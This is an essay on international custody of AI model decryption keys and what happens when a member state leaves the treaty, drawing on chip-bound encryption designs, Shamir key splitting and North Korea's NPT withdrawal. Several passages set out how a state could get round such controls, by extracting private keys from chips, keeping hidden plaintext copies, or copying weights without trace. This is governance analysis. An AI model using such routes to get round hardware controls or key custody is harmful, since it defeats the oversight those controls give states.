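# What happens to AI model keys held by an international custodian when a state leaves the treaty

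## What an international key custodian would hold

An international key custodian is a proposed institution that would control powerful AI models by controlling their keys, the secret numbers needed to decrypt them. It could be a treaty organisation or a group of states. The encrypted models would stay with the governments or companies that run them. Many proposals for international AI agreements borrow from nuclear arms control, and this one shares a weakness with nuclear treaties, which is that states can leave. North Korea, for example, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Withdrawal here means lawful exit under the treaty's terms, as opposed to cheating while still a member. Nobody is known to have built a key custodian for AI, so any account of what would happen to the keys when a member withdraws has to draw on written proposals, cryptography,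 treaty law and nuclear history.

### Weights, ciphertext and keys

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which its developer produces by running a training process on a very large number of chips. This process is slow and expensive, but the finished weights can be copied quickly and cheaply. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, makes a file of about two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk drive. Anyone who has that file and enough chips can run the model.

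Encryption lets someone have a file without being able to use it. An encryption program uses a key to turn the readable weights, called the plaintext, into a scrambled file of about the same size, called the ciphertext. If W is the weights and k is the key, the ciphertext is C = E(k, W), and decryption recovers the weights as W = D(k, C). The key is much smaller than either file, commonly 256 bits, or 32 bytes. That length allows about 10^77 different keys, and a machine testing 10^18 of them a second would need something like 10^51 years to try them all. A state that has C but not k has two terabytes of data it can't use. The key is also useless without the ciphertext, so a custodian could control a model by holding its key, without ever having a copy of the model.

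There is a gap in this protection. With present methods a large model cannot run at any practical speed while it is still scrambled, so the chip has to hold the plaintext in its own memory, where an engineer with the right access could copy it. The proposals deal with this by building the lock into the chip. They rely on public-key cryptography, in which each chip has a matched pair of keys: anyone may use the public one to encrypt, but only the private one, which never leaves the chip, can decrypt. A developer can then encrypt a model for a particular set of chips, and no others will open it. (In practice engineers would usually encrypt the big file once, under k, and then encrypt the 32 bytes of k separately for each chip.)

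*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed design for such a device, called a flexHEG. The AI chip and its memory sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller "guarantee processor". All data going in or out passes through that processor, which can encrypt the weights before they leave. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the private key. The circuit can also blow a large number of microscopic fuses on the AI chip, permanently disabling it. Authority to set the device's rules could lie with its owner alone, with a quorum of states, or with some set of actors in between.

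An early commercial version of a similar design already exists. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells hardware-isolated computing, released a standard called the Weight Custody Manifest, which Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes. The machine that is to run the model requests a single-use challenge from a key broker, a server that guards the decryption key. The machine's processor, and its AI chip where the rules require it, return signed evidence that ties the challenge to a measurement of the exact software running. The broker checks the certificates, the signatures and the freshness of the evidence. If everything matches, it seals the decryption key so that only that workload can open it; otherwise it releases no key. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and on AMD and Intel servers.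 The public test suite of 91 checks is a much weaker demonstration, because it runs on synthetic evidence and skips the cryptographic check of the AI chip.

In OPAQUE's standard the company that built the model sets the conditions. A treaty would put states in that position.

### The model-locking proposals

The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early sketch of the design that Petrie and colleagues later worked out, already included the idea of tying weights to specific devices. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) extends this to keys that an international body could issue. It proposes a "Pause Button" that would let governments halt the training of very large models, partly through "model locking". Chips would, by default, encrypt a model's weights during training whenever any part of them left the chip. Researchers could keep training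 and testing the model on those chips, but to deploy it elsewhere or give it to someone else they would need a key from an oversight body, which might be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a consortium of safety evaluators. The paper adds that "more advanced" schemes could require several parties to authorise a release jointly, which matters most for a treaty among rivals. For the lock to be binding, governments would have to confine large or high-risk training runs to chips that have it built in.

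*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), catalogues ways for states to check on one another, with a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China in mind. It describes a similar lock for a different purpose, which is to locate every running copy of a model. If only listed chips can decrypt the weights, states can find the running copies by finding those chips. This scheme has no custodian. The developer encrypts the weights to the chips' public keys, and the private keys sit inside the chips.

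This difference matters a great deal when a state withdraws. Under Scher and Thiergart's arrangement alone, a state that owns the listed chips leaves the treaty with a working model, because the chips in its own data centre contain everything needed to decrypt the file. Model locking, as Al Ramiah and colleagues describe it, is only somewhat better. A departing state that trained the model itself can presumably keep using it on the chips where it was trained, and Al Ramiah and colleagues describe no procedure for taking back a key once the oversight body has granted it.

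The custodian's role therefore matters. If it only stores a spare key for recovery, members need that key when they unlock the model afresh, for example on new chips. If it must approve every use, the model stops when the approvals stop, provided that each approval expires.

The second sort resembles mechanisms that other papers describe for chips rather than weights. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes "multiparty control", under which the chips for a large training run would start working only after all the parties had approved the job cryptographically. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes chips that need periodic authorisation from the company providing them. Either mechanism could in principle restrict the use of a finished model as well as the training of a new one.

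Scher and Thiergart also raise a more speculative option that needs no key. The custodian could hold part of the model itself, such as one of its many layers, and run that part in an internationally monitored data centre while the rest ran elsewhere. Nobody could then run the full model without the custodian's cooperation. They point out that the arrangement fails if the other side can work out what the missing part does or train a replacement for it.

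### How near the technology is

Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that model locking needs another 1–5 years of research. They rate it as highly resistant to tampering if secure hardware does the locking, but difficult to implement because manufacturers would have to change the chips. The 1–5 year figure deserves some caution because they take it from Scher and Thiergart's catalogue, where it applies to a different mechanism, keeping weights inside the data centre that trained them. The catalogue has a separate entry for weights that only certain chips can decrypt, with "medium" feasibility and a range of 2–4 years. The two ranges overlap, so the error makes little difference to the estimate, but it leaves the 1–5 year figure without independent support.

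Petrie and colleagues expect that very high physical security could take several years to achieve, and that early versions may have to compromise on it. They remain confident, as they were in their *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), that some variant is technically feasible. A more recent survey, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), is less encouraging about timing. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones most useful for verifying treaties are also the least mature. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop controls of this kind, and that getting them into enough data centres would take another 4 years. The total is 5.5 to 8 years. The estimate covers on-chip controls in general, so it is only a rough guide to locked weights.

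Another difficulty is that the scheme depends on private keys stored inside chips, which are physically located in some country. Scher and Thiergart judge that chip-bound decryption is unlikely to survive a physical attack unless manufacturers harden the chips substantially. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a later digest of the same work, notes that the security of current chips was not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a private key. A successful theft is also hard to detect from outside. Help Net Security, reporting on OPAQUE's standard, says that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the genuine chip or from someone who has extracted its key.

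Ansari argues that treaty hardware need not be impossible to break into, so long as a break-in leaves evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly relies on detecting the diversion of nuclear material rather than making it impossible. This approach seems reasonable for a member that wants to stay in good standing, but it is much less reassuring when a state has already announced its exit. That state controls the building where the chips are, can take as long as it likes to break into them, and loses little if someone notices a broken seal.

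Al Ramiah and colleagues also note that model locking restricts what outsiders can do with a model but does not prevent the laboratory that trained it from misusing it internally. Better engineering would not remove this limit. They describe model locking as a way to delay or gate deployment, to be combined with limits on training. Petrie and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a state that can manufacture chips could gradually leave any agreement based on their design by making chips without the guarantee processor.

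All of this remains a proposal. There is no public sign that any government has committed to placing model keys with an international body, though public reporting is weak evidence of what officials discuss in private. The closest events in 2026 involved one government acting alone. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to suspend foreign access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* recounts. It did so in an unpublished letter under export-control law. Access to Fable returned on July 1, while Mythos stayed restricted to approved US institutions. The letter was enough to cut off foreign customers because they had never possessed the weights, encrypted or not. President Macron of France complained that month about an American ability to "turn off the switch" from one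 day to the next, and a jointly held key would be one way to prevent a single government from doing so alone. It is unclear whether Washington would allow that. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the administration's unpublished framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

### Four states and five shares

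In a hypothetical case, four states, A, B, C and D, agree by treaty to lock a powerful model. A stores the encrypted model on its own disks and has the chips to run it in its own data centres. The members split the key into five shares, one for each state and one for a treaty office. They set a threshold of three, meaning that at least three holders must act together to use the key. Under the treaty's rules, the five holders together are the custodian.

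The key is split using an old and reliable method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The party preparing the shares treats the key as a number k, chooses two more numbers a and b at random, and forms the curve f(x) = k + ax + bx². The first holder receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(5). (Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime.) Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can recover f(0), which is k. Two points fit every possible value of k equally well, so two holders who pool their shares learn nothing about the key. The party preparing the shares sees the whole key at that moment, unless the holders use a method that generates it jointly.

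Five holders can form ten groups of three, four of which exclude A. Any three of the other four holders (the treaty office and three states) can therefore reach the threshold without A, while A has only one share and needs two of them to reach it.

A then announces that it is leaving. It keeps the ciphertext, because the file is already on its disks and the others cannot make it delete every copy. A's ability to use the model depends first on whether the other holders return, withhold or destroy the key, and on whether A can extract the key from a chip. It also depends on whether A has hidden a plaintext copy, which would need no key, and on how soon A could rebuild the model without the file.

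## North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nearest thing to a precedent for A's exit is North Korea, the first state to announce that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was monitoring nuclear fuel on North Korean soil, and when North Korea left, it took the fuel for its own use. The dates and quantities are known, although spent fuel is not much like an encrypted file.

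### Accession, inspection and the first notice

North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985, mainly to get nuclear technology. The Soviet Union had made membership a condition of supplying it, according to *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003) and the North Korean state news agency (KCNA, 2003). Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, under which they declare their nuclear material and IAEA inspectors check the declarations. North Korea should have concluded its safeguards agreement within 18 months, but the agreement did not come into force until 10 April 1992, more than six years after it joined.

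By then the country had a five-megawatt reactor of its own design at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site. The reactor had been running since 1986. Such a reactor turns some of the uranium in its fuel rods into plutonium. Engineers must chemically separate the plutonium from the spent rods, a step called reprocessing, before they can use it in a weapon.

On 4 May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first inventory. It declared a limited amount of separated plutonium, which it said came from a single reprocessing campaign in 1990. Inspectors took samples on six visits between May 1992 and February 1993 and compared the plutonium with the reprocessing waste, which should have matched it. The IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011), a report by the agency's director general, explains that the plutonium and the waste came from different irradiated material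 and different reprocessing activities. This indicated that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared, but the agency never found out how much more.

On 9 February 1993 the IAEA asked to see two sites where it suspected that North Korea was keeping nuclear waste. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military, and on 12 March it gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. The notice would have taken effect on 12 June. On 11 June, after talks with the United States, North Korea announced that it had suspended its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary, with one day of the notice period remaining. Article X, the treaty's withdrawal clause, does not mention suspending a notice, and this omission caused problems ten years later.

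In May 1994, with inspections still in dispute, North Korea began unloading about 8,000 spent fuel rods from the reactor without letting inspectors make the measurements that would have revealed the reactor's past operation. Its engineers then mixed the rods together in a cooling pond, which made that history even harder to reconstruct (Kile 2003, *Nuclear arms control, non-proliferation and ballistic missile defence*).

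The Agreed Framework, signed with the United States on 21 October 1994, ended the crisis. North Korea froze the reactor, the reprocessing plant and three other facilities. In return, a US-led consortium was to build it two reactors of a type less suited to making weapons material, and the United States was to arrange 500,000 tonnes of heating oil a year until the first reactor was ready. The spent rods stayed at Yongbyon in American-made canisters, according to remarks by the former US envoy Charles Pritchard reported by VOA. The IAEA sealed the frozen facilities, installed cameras and kept inspectors at the site permanently.

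This prevented reprocessing at the plant for eight years. The IAEA still could not settle the question of the undeclared plutonium, because North Korea refused some of the measurements the agency asked for.

### From cut seals to a nuclear test

In October 2002 US officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme for enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. North Korea denied having said so. In November the consortium announced that it would stop the oil deliveries. On 12 December North Korea wrote to the IAEA that it was ending the freeze, and asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras. It said it would remove them itself if the agency did not act quickly. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, replied the same day that this would breach the safeguards agreement, according to the IAEA's report to its board (2002). Two days later North Korea answered that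 the freeze was a matter between itself and the United States (Kerr, *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*).

North Korea cut the seals over four days. According to the IAEA (2002), it removed most of those at the reactor on 21 December and those at the pond holding the 8,000 rods on 22 December. It removed the seals at the fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants on 23 and 24 December. (Many accounts, including Kerr's, omit the first day and give the dates as 22–24 December.) North Korea ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, and the last two left on 31 December. The IAEA reported that they took the cut metal seals with them.

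On 10 January 2003 North Korea's government announced that it was leaving the NPT. In the same statement, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10*, it said that it had no intention of producing nuclear weapons and that its nuclear work would "at this stage" be confined to peaceful purposes.

The rods held an estimated 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 21 January 2004* (2004). The US Congressional Research Service (2004) considered this enough for five or six weapons. North Korea later said that it had finished reprocessing all the rods by the end of June 2003, a little over six months after it removed the seals at the pond on 22 December 2002.

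This figure is North Korea's own claim, and its officials had earlier given a different date. In April 2003 they claimed to have already reprocessed all 8,000 rods, which few people believed, according to the Congressional Research Service. Outsiders got their first look on 8 January 2004, when an unofficial American delegation visited Yongbyon and found the pond empty. The hosts let one member, the Los Alamos scientist Siegfried Hecker, handle a jar of what appeared to be plutonium metal, but he did not have the instruments to confirm it, the Arms Control Association reported. The visit therefore established that North Korea had moved the rods within about a year of removing the seals, but not when it had finished reprocessing them or whether it had finished at all.

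The interval was similar in 2009. Inspectors had returned to Yongbyon in July 2007 under a new agreement, and North Korea expelled them again in April 2009. This time the inspectors removed the seals themselves, on 15 April. Ten days later North Korea announced that it had begun reprocessing another load of spent fuel, and it reported finishing at the end of August, about four and a half months after the seals came off. The reprocessing dates again come from North Korea itself, but its two claims of four to six months are at least plausible for a plant of known design.

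North Korea conducted its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, three years and nine months after announcing its withdrawal. This interval is not a reliable measure of the time needed to turn the sealed rods into a bomb. North Korea had already said in February 2005 that it possessed nuclear weapons. It also reportedly reprocessed a second load of 8,000 rods between June and October 2005, so the plutonium in the test need not have come from the sealed rods. The IAEA has no independent information about the material used, although plutonium would fit what it knows of the programme.

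### Whether North Korea had left

Article X allows a member to leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state what the events are.

North Korea said that it had already given notice in 1993. It had suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice period ended, so it argued that only one day remained when it lifted the suspension on 10 January 2003, and that its membership ended on 11 January. KCNA published a longer version of the case on 22 January. It argued that North Korea had held a "unique status" since June 1993, neither fully in the treaty nor out of it, and that the safeguards agreement had been virtually suspended ever since. As evidence, it quoted remarks by an American diplomat and by Hans Blix, then head of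 the IAEA, that seemed to acknowledge the unusual position. The IAEA consistently held that the safeguards agreement remained binding.

Most legal experts rejected the one-day argument, according to Kile. This seems right, if only because any member could otherwise give notice once, suspend it on the last day, and keep the option of leaving on one day's notice indefinitely. The usual view was that the January announcement counted as a new notice, which ran out on 10 April 2003. Kile takes that date from du Preez and Potter, who point out that no NPT member had issued a statement confirming it, including Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the depositaries that receive the treaty's official notices.

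Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, was less sure that the three months had to run at all. He read the notice requirement as a promise rather than a condition. On this reading a state that leaves without notice has broken its promise, and may in theory owe reparation to any state that can show harm, but it may nevertheless have left. He also observed that the treaty lets each member judge for itself whether extraordinary events have occurred. International law may require it to judge in good faith, but the NPT has no procedure for deciding whether it did. (Other treaties handle exit differently, and the general law has its own rules.)

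The date mattered because, under Article 26 of its safeguards agreement, North Korea had to admit inspectors only as long as it was a party to the NPT. Carlson (2003), in *The crisis in North Korea*, attributes the IAEA board's decision to report North Korea to the Security Council on 12 February to the fact that this duty was still in force. On the usual view, the obligations North Korea was reported for violating had two months left to run. If North Korea's own dates for the reprocessing are roughly correct, it did part of the work before those obligations ended and the rest afterwards.

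The Security Council discussed the matter on 9 April, the day before the notice expired. China and Russia had opposed its involvement, and the Council's president reported only that members had expressed concern. North Korea had removed the seals at the pond 108 days before the meeting.

The NPT's members never settled whether North Korea was still a member. ElBaradei told the IAEA's board that the agency's responsibilities would remain uncertain until someone did, and that the members had given him no guidance. If North Korea was still a member, its full safeguards agreement applied and the agency should resume checking all the country's nuclear material. If it had left, an older agreement from 1977 should apply instead, which covered a research reactor and a small test assembly but not the reactor that had produced the 8,000 rods.

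The International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT*, written before the treaty's 2010 review conference, suggests why governments preferred to leave North Korea's status open. If the country came back, it would be convenient if its withdrawal had never been official. Accepting the withdrawal would also force the other members either to penalise North Korea for using a right that the treaty grants or to do nothing, which would suggest that a state may build up a weapons programme inside the treaty and then leave. At the 2005 review conference, the chair dealt with the problem by holding North Korea's nameplate aside. UN documents continued to list the country as a party, with a note that its status was uncertain.

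A key custodian would find it harder to leave A's status unresolved. The uncertainty about North Korea had little practical effect, because the IAEA had no access to Yongbyon between the end of 2002 and July 2007 whichever view was correct. A custodian that had to approve each use of a model would keep receiving A's requests after A announced its exit, and would have to grant or refuse them. Either answer would amount to a decision about A's status. A clause like Article 26 would add to the difficulty, because the custodian's legal authority over A's key would then lapse when it was most needed.

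### A seal and a lock

The Los Angeles Times' *North Korea Ratchets Up Its Nuclear Efforts* (2002) reported that North Korea had broken "locks" on the store of spent fuel. The IAEA (2002) called them seals, a difference that matters for the comparison with AI. A lock is supposed to keep people out, while a seal only shows whether someone has been in, because nobody can open it and put it back without leaving a mark.

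The seals at Yongbyon did what seals are meant to do, which is reveal tampering. The IAEA announced their removal from the pond the day it happened, and no government could have doubted what it meant. But the pond was in North Korea, at a site the government controlled, and the seals could not stop the government from taking the rods once it had decided to. It then had only to reprocess them chemically to get a stock of usable plutonium. For the previous eight years the main restraint had been political. North Korea was getting oil and the promise of two reactors, and it began cutting seals about five weeks after the consortium announced that the oil would stop.

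Key custody would, at least on paper, lock State A out of the model. State A has the ciphertext at home, much as North Korea had the fuel rods in its pond, but it could not get the key by expelling the inspectors and breaking the seals. The two further key shares it needs are in other countries, where its police and soldiers cannot simply seize them. This advantage disappears if State A can extract a usable key from its own chips.

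A plaintext copy of the weights hidden from the custodian would also defeat the lock. North Korea's undeclared plutonium posed a similar problem, because the IAEA could not seal material it had never seen. A State Department official told Kerr in January 2003 that US intelligence agencies believed North Korea had already built one or two weapons from plutonium it produced before the 1994 freeze. The CIA said publicly only that North Korea had enough plutonium for them.

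Inspectors in 1992 could at least tell that something was wrong, because making plutonium leaves waste that has to match the product. Removing plutonium from a store also leaves the store short. Copying model weights leaves the original file unchanged, so an inspector who checks it will find nothing missing. Monitoring might catch the copying as it happens, but an inspector who arrives a year later and has only the file to examine has no equivalent of the waste samples from Yongbyon.

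The plutonium in the 8,000 rods was enough for five or six bombs, and North Korea could use it only once, whereas A could duplicate a single plaintext copy of the model and run as many copies at once as it had chips for. A's return of the model would also be harder to verify. If North Korea had returned the rods, inspectors could have counted them and measured the plutonium inside. If A returned its disks, the custodian would learn only that A no longer had those disks, not whether it had kept other copies.

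## What withdrawal clauses say and what they leave out

The dispute over North Korea's status depended on a three-sentence withdrawal clause. Treaty drafters have reused most of its wording since the 1960s, and the published drafts of AI treaties borrow it too. The clause covers when a state may leave and how much warning it must give. It has no rule for what happens to a jointly held key, because none of the arms control treaties that contain it gave members such a key or anything much like one.

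### The standard clause

Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, trace Article X's "extraordinary events" test to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests above ground. Both men had helped negotiate the NPT, Bunn for the United States and Timerbaev for the Soviet Union. The American and British draft of the 1963 treaty, written in 1962, listed specific grounds for leaving, such as a violation by another member or a nuclear test by a country outside the treaty. The drafters were probably thinking of China, which tested its first bomb in 1964. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, held that any state could abandon a treaty that had come to conflict with its supreme interests, and he opposed any wording that hinted at China. The negotiators compromised on "extraordinary events" and dropped a proposal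 that would have let a departing state call a conference of all the members to assess the situation.

American and Soviet negotiators adapted the clause for the NPT by adding the notice to the UN Security Council and the statement of reasons. Later treaties kept the statement of reasons but varied the notice period and who must be notified.

| Treaty | Notice period | Recipient of the notice | Statement of reasons |
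|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | 3 months | All members | No |
| NPT (1968) | 3 months | All members and the Security Council | Yes |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | 6 months | The other member | Yes |
| New START (2010) | 3 months | The other member | Yes |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months | UN Secretary-General | Yes |

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys the exit terms of several arms control treaties such as the ABM Treaty, which restricted American and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles, and New START, which capped American and Russian strategic weapons until it expired. Finke gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but the treaty requires three. Three months is short for a treaty. In a sample of 86 international agreements that Finke cites, a four-month notice period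 would fall at the 28th percentile, so most of them required more than four months.

The nuclear ban treaty, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, has the longest notice period of the five, at 12 months. If the departing state is a party to an armed conflict when that period runs out, it remains bound by the treaty until the conflict ends. A rule like this would matter for State A in the hypothetical case, because a government at war has more reason than usual to want a powerful model free of outside control. The rule would also be hard to enforce during a war.

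### Who judges the reasons

Kirgis read Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as letting each member judge its own reasons for leaving. Bunn and Timerbaev argue from the negotiating record that the right to leave is conditional. In those negotiations, Egypt's delegate said that withdrawal should not be at the absolute discretion of the departing state. Brazil asked for more grounds for leaving but got little support. It also asked why a departing state should have to report to the Security Council, whose job is to keep the peace, not to manage treaty membership. The American delegate replied that the Council should discuss a situation that could affect international peace. The Soviet delegate added that hearing the reasons directly from the departing state would help the Council do its work.

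Bunn and Timerbaev conclude that the Council may weigh a state's reasons for leaving and, if the exit threatens the peace, may delay it, prevent it or attach conditions to it. They also think the reasons North Korea gave in 1993 fail the test. One was a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea, which had held similar exercises many times before, and the other was alleged bias among the IAEA's inspectors.

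In *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, Joyner, a legal scholar at the University of Alabama, reaches the same conclusion as Kirgis from the wording of the clause. A member may leave if "it decides" that the events have jeopardised its interests, and its notice need only list the events "it regards" as having done so. In Joyner's view, the only limit is good faith, meaning that the state must be sincere and must not use its reasons as a pretext. Other governments and the Security Council may criticise the decision but cannot overrule it.

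Joyner's main example is the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002. President Bush explained that the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and "rogue" states. His explanation described a gradual change over thirty years and hardly identified an extraordinary event, but no government, including Russia's, challenged its legal validity. Joyner also cites the legal scholar Masahiko Asada, who agrees with Kirgis that a defective notice does not cancel an exit. Asada compares the notice rule to the UN Charter's requirement that states report acts of self-defence to the Security Council. Governments often fail to report, but few would argue that this turns self-defence into aggression.

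Joyner's reading fits the words better. The ABM example is weaker than he suggests, because that treaty had only two members and, as Bunn and Timerbaev point out, gave the Security Council no role. But Bunn and Timerbaev's argument depends largely on powers the Council has anyway. Under the UN Charter, it can act against a threat to the peace whether or not a state had good reasons for leaving a treaty. The United States had moved towards Joyner's position by 2005, when its delegation told the NPT's review conference that withdrawal was a "sovereign right".

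The Council would be an unreliable safeguard for a key custodian. It can act only with nine votes and no veto from its five permanent members, and China's opposition helped prevent strong action against North Korea in 1993 and 2003. The United States and China, the two countries most likely to have models that others want to lock, are both permanent members, so either could veto any resolution to restrain its own exit.

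Iran may soon provide another test of Article X. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the Iranian MP Malek Shariati introduced a bill requiring withdrawal a few weeks before the NPT review conference opened on 27 April. In June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war, which allowed 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. That period ended on 17 August with the outcome of the talks unclear. *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (Xinhua, 2026) quotes Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, as saying in September that the government had not decided.

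The pressure inside Iran has grown since then. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, urged the authorities to discuss leaving the treaty. TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reports that Ebrahim Azizi, chairman of parliament's national security commission, said on 23 November that legislators had drafted and registered withdrawal bills, and that parliament would pass one urgently once the state decided to leave. But the foreign ministry's spokesman said the ministry had heard of no such decision and that Iran remained a party, according to Fakti's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. There is no sign that Iran has sent the notice that would start the three months.

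If Iran does withdraw, its reasons will probably be stronger than North Korea's. Military strikes on a member's nuclear facilities are extraordinary and bear directly on the treaty's subject. American economic pressure meets those criteria much less well, though one MP quoted by DW called withdrawal the "best response" to it. On Joyner's reading, Iran could sincerely rely on either reason.

Fakti also reports that Tehran says it still accepts its obligations but cannot follow every inspection procedure as usual because of the strikes. A member can evidently reduce its cooperation a long way without giving notice, so a clause on keys that took effect only on notice would not apply to a state that behaved like this.

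### The default rules

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) fills some of the gaps that treaties leave. China is a party to it. The United States signed but never ratified it, although it accepts many of the provisions as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to leave a treaty under the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the members consent. Under Article 56, a state can leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the members intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give at least 12 months' notice. In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that it could not leave unless every other member agreed.

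Under Article 60, if A commits a material breach, such as violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, the other members may unanimously agree to suspend or end the treaty, in whole or in part, either with A alone or among all members. A state that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and A without the others' agreement. If one member's breach radically changes every member's position, as it might in an arms control treaty, any other member may suspend its own obligations.

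Article 60 would give B, C and D a legal basis for refusing A's requests to use the key if they caught A making a secret copy, even though A was still a member. But if the other holders refused A's requests without good cause, A could accuse them of a material breach and suspend its own duties in response. Russia made a similar argument when it suspended its participation in New START before the treaty expired, claiming, as Finke records, that the United States had not complied.

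Article 62 allows a state to leave when circumstances have changed fundamentally, but only if the original circumstances were an essential basis of the members' consent, the change radically transforms what they still have to do, and the members did not foresee it. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected a similar plea by Hungary in a dispute with Slovakia over a dam project on the Danube, and held that such pleas should succeed only in exceptional cases.

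Finke suggests that an AI treaty might meet the test if a country outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members had. But drafters already worry about this, so a member would find it hard to claim that nobody foresaw it, particularly if the negotiators had discussed the possibility before deciding whether to include an exit clause.

### Whether Article 70 preserves a hold on the key

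Once A's withdrawal takes effect, Article 70 determines what survives. It releases A from any further duty to perform the treaty, but preserves any "right, obligation or legal situation" that the parties created by carrying out the treaty before the exit. Both rules are defaults, which the members can replace with their own terms.

The remaining holders would argue that depositing the key was a completed act. Each received its share while A was a member, and A's exit does not change the legal situation this created. A state that leaves an organisation does not normally get back the fees it has paid. A would answer that custody is a continuing service. A let the others hold the key for the purposes of a treaty that no longer binds it, and a holder whose authority has ended should return what it holds.

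Either argument could persuade a court, and there is no known ruling on anything like a deposited key. Article 70 seems to help the holders somewhat more than A, because it contains no rule obliging them to return the shares and A would have to find one elsewhere. It helps the holders less if they want to do more than keep the shares.

Winning this point would not be enough for the custodian, because Article 70 would also release A from its own duties, including any promise to keep the weights encrypted, admit inspectors or leave its chips sealed. Even if B, C and D lawfully kept their shares of the key, A could lawfully break into the chips to get it.

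The words "of the parties" refer to the states that joined the treaty. They don't include a company that developed the model, and probably wouldn't include the treaty office. The company's and the office's rights would depend on contracts, national law or the agreement that set up the office.

Governments faced a similar problem after North Korea left the NPT. In 2005 the European Union's 25 members agreed on a common position, which Bunn and Timerbaev quote and support. Under it, nuclear material and facilities developed for peaceful purposes should stay under safeguards after a withdrawal. The departing state should also stop using anything it had acquired from another country, and those items should be frozen so that they could be dismantled or returned to the supplier. Japan urged suppliers to write a right to demand such returns into their contracts. That year's review conference agreed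 on no substantive conclusions, so none of these proposals became treaty rules. The proposals do suggest that governments did not expect the default law to secure these results.

The European position distinguishes between what a state made itself and what it received, and this distinction applies fairly well to AI. If B had supplied the locked model to A as a benefit of membership, B would have a good claim to stop A from using it after A left. If A had trained the model itself, the better parallel is the facilities that were to stay under safeguards regardless of their origin. A would be much less likely to accept that rule.

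### Exit terms in the AI drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) stays closest to the nuclear model. Its draft treaty would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 operations, a limit that the members could revise. A state could leave if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. It would have to send a notice with its reasons to the UN Secretary-General, and the withdrawal would take effect six months after the notice arrived.

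The draft's exit clause does not mention weights or keys. Elsewhere, the draft requires members to prohibit the "possession" of systems above the limit, which presumably covers the weights of a banned model. This duty would end when a state left, and the draft would not require the state to destroy the weights or hand them over before leaving.

MIRI's draft is far stricter. Its *Article XV* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book arguing that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every cognitive task, would lead to human extinction if developers built it with anything like present methods. The article uses the standard "extraordinary events" test but extends the notice period to 12 months and does not require a statement of reasons. During those months, the departing state would have to help the treaty's agency certify that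 the state could not train or deploy dangerous AI after it left. It would also have to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The other members could still take "Protective Actions" against it as a non-member, which may include force.

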